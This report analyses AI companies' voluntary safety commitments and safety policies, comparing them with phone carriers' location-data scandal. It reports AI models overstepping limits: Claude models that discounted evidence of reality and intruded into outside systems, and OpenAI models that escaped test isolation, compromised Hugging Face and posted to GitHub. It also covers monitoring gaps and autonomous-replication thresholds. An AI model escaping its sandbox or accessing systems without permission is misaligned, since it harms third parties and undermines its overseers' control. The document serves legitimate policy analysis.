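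The large carriers sold access to customers' locations through two middlemen, LocationSmart and Zumigo. The two companies resold it to others, some of which resold it again. Many uses were ordinary, such as sending a tow truck to a stranded driver. The carriers generally left the last company in the chain to get the customer's consent, and relied on contracts and that company's assurances that it had. The location came from the mobile network, so customers couldn't block these sales by changing an app's settings.

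In May 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Securus, which provides phone services to prisons, had let police look up the location of almost any phone in the country. The data passed from the carriers through LocationSmart and then 3Cinteractive to Securus. Police were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document, but a Missouri sheriff, Cory Hutcheson, obtained locations by uploading irrelevant papers. The carriers said they would wind down their sales of location data. But in January 2019 a journalist at *Motherboard* paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a T-Mobile phone, using data that had passed through Zumigo and another reseller.

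The FCC fined the carriers in April 2024, nearly six years after the first report.

| Carrier | Fine | Appeal court's decision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | $80.1 million | Upheld (D.C. Circuit, August) |
| AT&T | $57.3 million | Overturned (Fifth Circuit, April) |
| Verizon | $46.9 million | Upheld (Second Circuit, June) |
| Sprint, by then part of T-Mobile | $12.2 million | Upheld (D.C. Circuit, August) |

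The fines were for breaking a federal law that requires carriers to protect customer information, not for breaking CTIA's guidelines. The carriers argued that the law covered only location data connected with voice calls, not the data they had sold. The Second and D.C. Circuits rejected this argument.

The Fifth Circuit overturned AT&T's fine on other grounds. It held that the Constitution entitled AT&T to a jury trial, so the FCC could not act as prosecutor, judge and jury. The other two courts said the carriers could have had a jury trial by refusing to pay and waiting for the government to sue. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases. It took up how the FCC may impose fines, not whether customers had consented.

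The Securus case looks mainly like non-compliance rather than lost coverage. The guidelines applied to the location of an identifiable phone, and people whom the sheriff tracked had not agreed to be tracked. Carriers could already locate phones through their networks when CTIA wrote the guidelines, so no new technology had put this tracking outside the guidelines' scope.

Coverage was also incomplete, because most of the resellers and bounty hunters at the end of the chain did not belong to CTIA. At best, their contracts required them to follow its rules, and each further sale made those contracts harder to police. In the formula from the first section, this reduces the signatories' share, although the cause was how carriers sold the data, not a change in technology.

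Smartphone apps weakened the agreements in a way that had more to do with technology. An app can get a phone's location from the operating system and sell it to a data broker without involving the carrier. The 2010 guidelines were meant to apply to any technology, including apps, but most app developers had never agreed to follow them. When the carriers stopped selling location data to middlemen in 2019, buyers could still get similar data from apps.

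### Why did the 911 promises fare better?

The FCC turned the 911 promises into law, but a binding rule helped only when somebody noticed a problem and pressed the FCC to act. The law on customer information also applied to carriers throughout the years in which they sold location data, yet the FCC did not propose fines until February 2020.

Call centre staff knew when a caller's location was missing or wrong, and their associations, APCO and NENA, could take the problem to the FCC. Customers usually had no way to find out that carriers had sold their locations, so they depended on journalists to discover the sales. No organisation had negotiated the guidelines on their behalf.

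Emergency calls also attract unusual political support, since few companies want to argue publicly against helping ambulances find people. That support alone might explain much of the difference, and three cases from one industry are too few to separate its effect from the call centres' influence.

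## Do AI companies' pledges to governments cover systems that act through tools?

The phone carriers' first promise on texting 911 named SMS, so it did not cover the apps that were replacing SMS. Seven AI companies made a set of joint promises to the US government in July 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. They and their rivals now sell agents, which act through tools such as a browser or a terminal. The 2023 text did list tool use among the things companies should test, but its most important promises apply only when a company releases a model to the public.

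### From answering to acting

A chatbot receives a question and returns text, and any harm depends on what a person then does with it. An agent is often the same model with extra software around it. For example, if someone asks it to find out why a website is slow, the model writes a command, the software runs it on a real computer and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. It may repeat this hundreds of times before anyone looks at the work.

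An agent may also hold passwords and have access to a company's accounts or the open internet, so a mistake can do damage before a person has read any of its output. Over a long task, even small error rates add up. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, and errors are independent, the agent has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a bad one (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An agent can also do harm before customers have access to it, because staff at the company that built it test and use it first.

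### Who promised what

The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce, joined that September (Saenz, *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

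Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. They included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, whereas nearly all the 2023 signatories were American. The companies repeated the eight earlier commitments in shortened form. Each company was to set out in its safety framework the level at which it would regard severe risks as intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

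President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page document on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. The accord describes four layers of oversight:

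1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
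|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | Seven companies, rising to 16 | Sixteen companies, rising to 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| **Scope** | Generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier | General-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Frontier models, in training and deployment |
| **Duration** | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | No end date; companies must explain changes of approach in public | No end date reported; the steps may later become law |
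| **Enforcement** | None | None, though each company must publish a framework that outsiders can read | None announced; a White House task force has since set deadlines |

All six companies in the last column had also signed the Seoul text, and all but xAI had signed the 2023 one. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 and Seoul texts but not the third. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of them, although they publish models that anyone can download and turn into an agent. Even perfect wording would therefore leave some agents uncovered, because the signatories do not account for all the activity.

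The 2023 scope clause is also hard to apply because it is unclear whether its threshold moves over time. Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained at the time that the pledges concerned only future models superior to those already available. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every agent on sale in 2026 is in scope. If the frontier moves with the industry, the promises cover only models more powerful than any before them, and exclude a cheaper, weaker model even if it can break into a computer system. The named examples favour the first reading, but the drafters could have written "the July 2023 frontier" if they wanted a fixed standard, and nobody is responsible for settling the question.

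### The eight commitments, one by one

The fact sheet is a poor guide to what the companies promised about agents. It says that testing will cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and wider effects on society, but it does not mention tools. The full text commits the companies to giving significant attention to "system interaction and tool use", including a model's ability to control physical systems. It also lists self-replication, a model's ability to make copies of itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* highlighted self-replication as one of the dangers companies would test for.

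According to the fact sheet, companies will ensure that users know when content is AI-generated, for example through watermarks, which are marks in the content that software can detect. The full text limits this commitment to audio and visual content.

The table below uses the full text.

| 2023 commitment | Does it cover agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangers, with outside experts | Partly applies | Names tool use, hacking and self-replication, but the duty attaches to major public releases of new models |
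| 2. Share information on risks with other companies and governments | Still applies | Covers dangerous or emerging abilities of any kind, whether or not the model is public |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Still applies | Concerns theft or leaks of the model, however the company uses it |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | Partly applies | Includes unsafe behaviour, but outsiders can seldom examine an agent that only staff can use |
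| 5. Label AI-generated content | Does not reach | Audio and visual content only; most of what an agent produces is text, code and actions |
| 6. Report publicly on abilities and limits | Partly applies | Requires a report for significant public releases, not for internal use |
| 7. Research risks to society | Still applies | General enough to include agents, but does not require any particular study of them |
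| 8. Use AI on major social problems | Still applies | An agent can serve this purpose as well as a chatbot can |

Seven of the eight 2023 commitments cover agents. The exception is the commitment to identify AI-generated content, which doesn't cover text. This gap existed from the start, because chatbots also produced mostly text, but it matters more now that agents send emails and fill in forms. The commitment doesn't require companies to tell people when a written message comes from an agent. A phone call in a synthetic voice would count as audio, but the commitment exempts the default voices of AI assistants.

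The commitments that still apply in full are less helpful than the table might suggest. Numbers 7 and 8 would be hard to break. Under number 2, companies agree to "work toward" sharing information and to set up or join a forum for it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed one within a week of the announcement, but the text does not require a company to report a specific accident to anyone.

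Number 3 is more demanding, and agents may have widened its scope. It limits unreleased weights to people whose jobs require access, and calls for a programme to detect insider threats. The drafters presumably had employees in mind, but an agent that works on a company's internal network can also be an insider, and the wording doesn't exclude it.

The three promises that only partly apply to agents are those on testing, outside reports of flaws, and public reporting. They are also the most likely to reveal a dangerous agent.

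### Promises that wait for a release

Suppose a company tests a new model in March and releases it as a chatbot. In September it connects the same model to a browser and a terminal and sells the result as an agent. The testing promise covers "major public releases of new models", and the company has not released a new model. It could also say that it tested for the effects of tool use in March, as it had promised. But it may not have chosen the agent's tools by then, so those tests may not have covered them.

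Suppose the company never sells the agent and instead uses it to work on the company's own code. Because there is no release, commitments 1 and 6 do not require a test or a report, however capable the agent is. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

Release was a sensible point for a check in 2023, because a chatbot did most of its harm through the people who used it, and few people used it before release. As companies give unreleased models more tools and longer tasks, a growing share of the risk comes before release, while the text stays the same. This drift differs from the loss in the car repair memorandum, because the drafters of the 2023 text anticipated the new technology. They listed the right dangers but tied the check to release, which now comes too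 late for some of them.

One argument for still tying reports to releases is that releases are public, so anyone can see whether the promised report appeared. Outsiders don't know when a company's staff start using a new agent, so they can't tell whether a report is missing. The ad companies had a similar problem with browser fingerprinting, which outsiders could not check without the companies' help.

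The Seoul text goes further, committing companies to assessing risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It applies to systems as well as models, so it would cover the agent in the September example even though the model inside it was old. It also commits companies to considering the context in which they develop a model, which on a natural reading includes tests and internal use.

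But the Seoul commitments concern severe risks, and each company decides in its own framework what counts as severe and what to test for. Although the wording covers internal agents, it may lead to very little action if a company sets its thresholds high.

The US government also has a voluntary arrangement for examining models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies discussed it at the White House in August 2026. An executive order that June had called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This is better than no early access, but the timing still depends on a release. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check which systems it covers.

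### Four intrusions during security tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models did not act as Anthropic intended. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

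Mascellino reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the environments that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped as "supposedly secure".

The incidents show that the 2023 text has little about how companies should run tests. Under Commitment 1, companies are to examine whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and Anthropic was running tests of that general kind. Because the text doesn't cover how to keep a test away from strangers' computers, a company could carry out every test it calls for and still cause an intrusion. The commitment on model weights doesn't address this because it concerns theft of the models, and the harm came from what the models did to other people's systems.

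The information-sharing commitment fits Anthropic's disclosures better, because the company told other developers and governments about a danger they might also face. Anthropic went further than the text required by publishing its findings instead of sharing them only within an industry forum.

Under the Seoul text, a company should probably have considered the risk beforehand, because testing is part of developing a model. It is less clear whether four intrusions amount to a "severe" risk, and an assessment that looked only for catastrophic outcomes could have found nothing to report.

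Of the three, only the 2026 accord plainly covers what happened. It says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to the series of disclosures from signatories. The leaders signed the accord 20 days after Anthropic disclosed the last of the four cases.

The signatories took more than three years from July 2023 to promise that their own models would not break into computer systems. That is close to the three and a half years the advertising industry's code took to deal with Flash cookies. Measured from Anthropic's first disclosure, the delay was two months. The right starting date depends on what the 2023 drafters could have foreseen. They knew that models might learn to hack, and asked companies to test for it, but they may not have expected the testing itself to cause an accident.

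Better wording in 2023 probably would not have prevented the intrusions. Anthropic already believed that it had isolated the models, so it would have thought it was keeping a promise to isolate them. An outside check of the test set-up might have caught the mistake. The accord's third layer could lead to such checks, depending on what the auditors examine.

### What the compliance scores measure

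Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they had kept the 2023 commitments. The average score was just over 50%, but for protecting model weights it was only 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54% (16 × 17 ÷ 5).

Some of these zeros may reflect secrecy, since the study counted only public evidence and companies have good reason to keep security measures private. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to say how they are meeting them, in a form that others can verify. A detailed public account of security measures could help an attacker, so as a compromise, an auditor could report only that the measures exist and work.

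These scores measure disclosure and compliance, not how much the commitments cover. Companies scored badly on the model weights commitment, although it still covers agents in full. A company could also earn full marks on testing and public reporting even though those commitments covered only part of its agents' risky work. If 60% of that work took place before release or outside it, the two commitments would cover only the other 40%.

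Two of the study's other recommendations concern coverage more directly: making vague commitments more specific, and accounting for AI supply chains, in which one company trains a model and others build products on it. Agents make those chains longer. If a software firm connects another company's model to a customer's email and payment accounts, the developer knows the model, the software firm chose the tools, and the customer granted the access. The main testing duty in the 2023 text applies to new models, so it is unclear who should test the combined system.

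### After the change of administration

The White House announced the 2023 commitments as a first step. In its fact sheet, the White House said it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. President Biden signed the order that October, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The commitments did not depend on the order. The companies had said they intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and no such federal regulation did. State and European laws now cover some of the same issues, but the text does not specify whose regulations count, or what happens if regulations replace only some of the eight promises.

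The companies said little in public about whether they still felt bound by their commitments. In March 2025 *TechCrunch* reported that Anthropic had removed a list of the Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them, that its transparency pages still reflected its progress, and that it would add a section to make the connection clear. That same month, OpenAI sent the new administration proposals asking for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. Those requests do not show whether OpenAI still regarded the 2023 commitments as current.

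A promise without an expiry date can lose its hold without anyone renouncing it. If a company stops mentioning the promise and later fails to keep it, outsiders have to guess whether the company broke the promise or thought it had ended.

The 2026 accord makes this harder to judge. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the signatories were already taking some of its steps or had promised them before. The accord goes further than the 2023 text does on training and on models that break into systems. By Mascellino's account, though, its reports go to a committee of directors, whereas the companies in 2023 promised to report to the public. If the signatories come to treat the accord as replacing the 2023 text, the public could lose those reports even as the promises cover more of what companies do internally.

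### Is the 2026 accord good enough?

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The accord states that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

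There is also a practical argument for letting companies check themselves. Trump said it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological progress had helped make an earlier congressional report on AI policy "obsolete". If legislators' proposals go out of date so quickly, companies may be better placed to keep the rules current. But the 2023 commitments are a weak example of companies doing so. The White House reworded their scope clause two months after announcing them, and the later signatories joined without any new language on internal use.

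Some infrastructure for outside checks already exists. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with contributions from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. It also reports that the six companies already followed several of the accord's practices, and that existing safeguards do not always work. A pledge to have controls is therefore more useful if the controls must also pass a test.

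Critics object mainly to the lack of enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much when hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he left out the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive the public.

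Wheeler (2026) notes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor who asks whether a company's controls work will start with the controls the company chose. If those controls don't cover agents that staff use internally, the audit could be favourable even though the gap remains.

The clause on hacking does not mention any particular tool or stage of development, so it should age better than a promise tied to release. But it leaves unclear whose intentions make access "unintended". In Anthropic's four cases, the access was clearly unintended, since neither the company nor the owners of the systems wanted the models there. If a customer tells an agent to enter a rival's computer, the customer intends the access but the developer presumably does not. A company could read the clause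 as covering only accidents, or as a promise to stop its models from hacking for anyone.

The accord gained some structure in December, when a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton agreed deadlines with the companies. LaCasse reports that they must set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a date. Once the deadlines pass, it will at least be clear whether the six companies created the bodies they promised. But someone would have to publish what the auditors were allowed to see before outsiders could tell whether those bodies examine agents at work inside the companies.

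## How have AI companies' own safety policies changed as models improved?

The 2026 accord lets each company decide the scope of its own oversight. AI developers set out many of those decisions in safety policies, which they can rewrite without anyone else's consent. Anthropic had rewritten its policy eight times by July 2026. OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems.

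Anthropic and OpenAI have both added to the risks and duties their safety policies cover, as well as removing some. But Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever it can't make a model safe, and OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 includes stronger protection against model theft and filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify safeguards for models several generations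 away.

Under the policy, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

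To keep such a promise, a company has to recognize when a model is getting close to a dangerous ability. Developers often measure progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power they use in training with improvements in how efficiently they use it. The first version called for a 6x buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model still had only about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

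Suppose a company runs its full tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and its warning level is meant to leave a sixfold buffer before the dangerous level. A model just below the warning level at one test will have four times as much effective compute at the next, still short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). If the real buffer is only threefold, the model could pass the dangerous level between tests. The rule therefore worked only if someone could measure the buffer.

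### Looser testing rules and new risks

Anthropic found that it couldn't measure the buffer with any confidence, so version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, instead required informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for this and most of the other revisions.

The same version lengthened the maximum time between full tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic also stopped naming the tests in advance, because a fixed list could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Staff instead had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

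In 2023 Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication, which roughly means copying itself and keeping itself running without human help. Under version 2.0 of its policy, reaching that threshold no longer triggered those safeguards automatically and led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought this level of ability called for ASL-3 safeguards.

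Other changes in version 2.0 made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, required written reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, and asked staff and outside experts for more criticism.

Anthropic also admitted to some non-compliance with the first version. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- the latest tests finished three days late
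- staff replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the old text could be read as requiring
- some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability
- the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the 6x buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. But in three of the four cases, the new version changed the rule that Anthropic had broken. It lengthened the interval, cleared up the ambiguity and removed the fixed buffer. Conduct that had breached the old policy could now comply, the reverse of what happened when the advertising industry widened its privacy code and existing conduct became a breach. A better compliance record after October 2024 therefore wouldn't by itself show that Anthropic had become more careful.

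The next two revisions were smaller. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. It also dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. The company preferred to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from many people getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through jailbreak prompts than through theft by an employee.

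That argument is plausible, but the timing invites suspicion. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect and had to start meeting the standard. It is unclear from the changelog whether the company could have met the wider standard.

### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

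Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Companies also release more powerful models before such studies finish.

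Anthropic had hoped that models reaching these thresholds would persuade governments and other developers to act. But uncertain results made a weak case for action, and American politics had moved towards competition and growth. The company also doubted that it could provide the highest levels of protection alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

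Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since outsiders would have found such a change much harder to spot than an openly weaker promise.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the remaining danger and explains why the company believes the benefits justify it. The reports cover all public models and some internal ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. On internal models, Anthropic's policy now covers more than the 2023 White House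 commitments do.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments. By April 2026 the company had met two, including one to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Overall, the new version requires Anthropic to disclose more about its risks to the public but to take less action when those risks are high.

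### Redefining the research threshold

Several of the remaining duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

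Anthropic gives an example of progress at twice the normal speed. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, two years' progress in one year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

The company has redefined this test twice since February 2026. Readers had pointed out that the wording in version 3.0 could mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 the company clarified that it meant progress in AI abilities overall. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, covers the case where progress from other sources has slowed to half its old rate and AI tools bring the total back to where it was. The model hasn't crossed the threshold in that case, even though the tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would be without them.

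Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect AI improving itself faster and faster, which a steady overall rate of progress doesn't suggest. Even so, the company in this example would depend on AI for half of its progress without owing the duties that apply to highly capable models. A separate threshold, for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, might cover some of the danger. Anthropic admits that the research threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

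Version 3.4 tightened one disclosure rule and loosened another. Anthropic must now say where it has removed material from a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to share the complete report with all staff who hold regular clearance, only with 200 employees.

### OpenAI's levels changed meaning

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* describes risk-based limits on developing or deploying models. OpenAI rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical. According to a forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company was to test models at least every time effective compute doubled, and to rate them before and after applying safeguards.

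The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has only two levels, High and Critical, both based on what a model can do before accounting for its safeguards. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, it must sufficiently reduce the risks during development as well.

The same rating can therefore mean different things in OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 policies. A model might be very good at hacking but have strong safeguards. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI might have rated it high before safeguards and medium after them, and the second rating would have decided whether the company could release it. Under the 2025 version, the model stays High, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. When the company released a Critical model in September 2026, nobody could tell from the label alone whether the 2023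 rules would have allowed it.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, argues that the two lower levels were worth keeping because they helped people compare models along a scale, even though every new model was at least medium in practice. Their removal probably matters less than the change in what the remaining levels measure, since neither of the lower levels prevented a release.

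OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and quoted the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. A model with that much influence seems capable of causing severe harm, though ordinary political advertising may well belong in a different policy.

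The 2025 version was stricter in other respects. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced Safeguards Reports, which explain how the company checks that its protections work. The framework also began to deal properly with misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, called this much better than the old text's single sentence on alignment, but objected that the new version didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. It also raised concerns about the thresholds for hacking.

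### What rivals can change

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a competitor clause, which makes a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

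That last condition sets a minimum, but the minimum depends on how protective the rival's safeguards are. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50%. If OpenAI dropped to 60%, it would still be more protective. It would then have to argue that the change added little to the overall danger, which would be easier the worse the rival's system already was.

By contrast, Anthropic has no general duty to delay a dangerous model, but clauses in Appendix A of its current policy create one in some situations. The last row of the table follows from what the first three rows omit.

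| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
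| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The fourth situation may be the most likely in a close race. Anthropic would still have to explain its decision to go ahead. If it justified that decision mainly by citing the risks other developers already posed, it would have to publish what it knew about those developers' models and safeguards. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would also have to approve the Risk Report.

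The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant rival, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. Suppose there were five rivals, all with good safeguards, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all five only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the duty could fail to take effect even though every rival had good safeguards.

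### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, the day before, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

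OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards reduced to show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also compromised Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target.

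According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete the tests they had been given.

The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to control risks during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had rated Sol as High and didn't rate any model Critical until September, so the duty hadn't taken effect for either of the models involved. The framework covered both models, but its threshold for this duty was above the level of ability that caused the harm. Its provisions on internal deployment might have applied, depending on whether a security test counts as deployment.

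OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the company already had adequate protection but wasn't using it where the models were most likely to attack something. The White House testing commitments had a similar weakness because they were tied to releases.

OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and its largest runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results), which it considered the most dangerous activities. It hadn't monitored every training run or every other session in which a model used tools, so a model with a terminal could take real actions without an automated system checking them.

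### OpenAI's response

OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then let the work resume in stages under stricter controls. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

A second problem, which OpenAI announced on 7 August, was that its unreleased model Astra had done so well in tests that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

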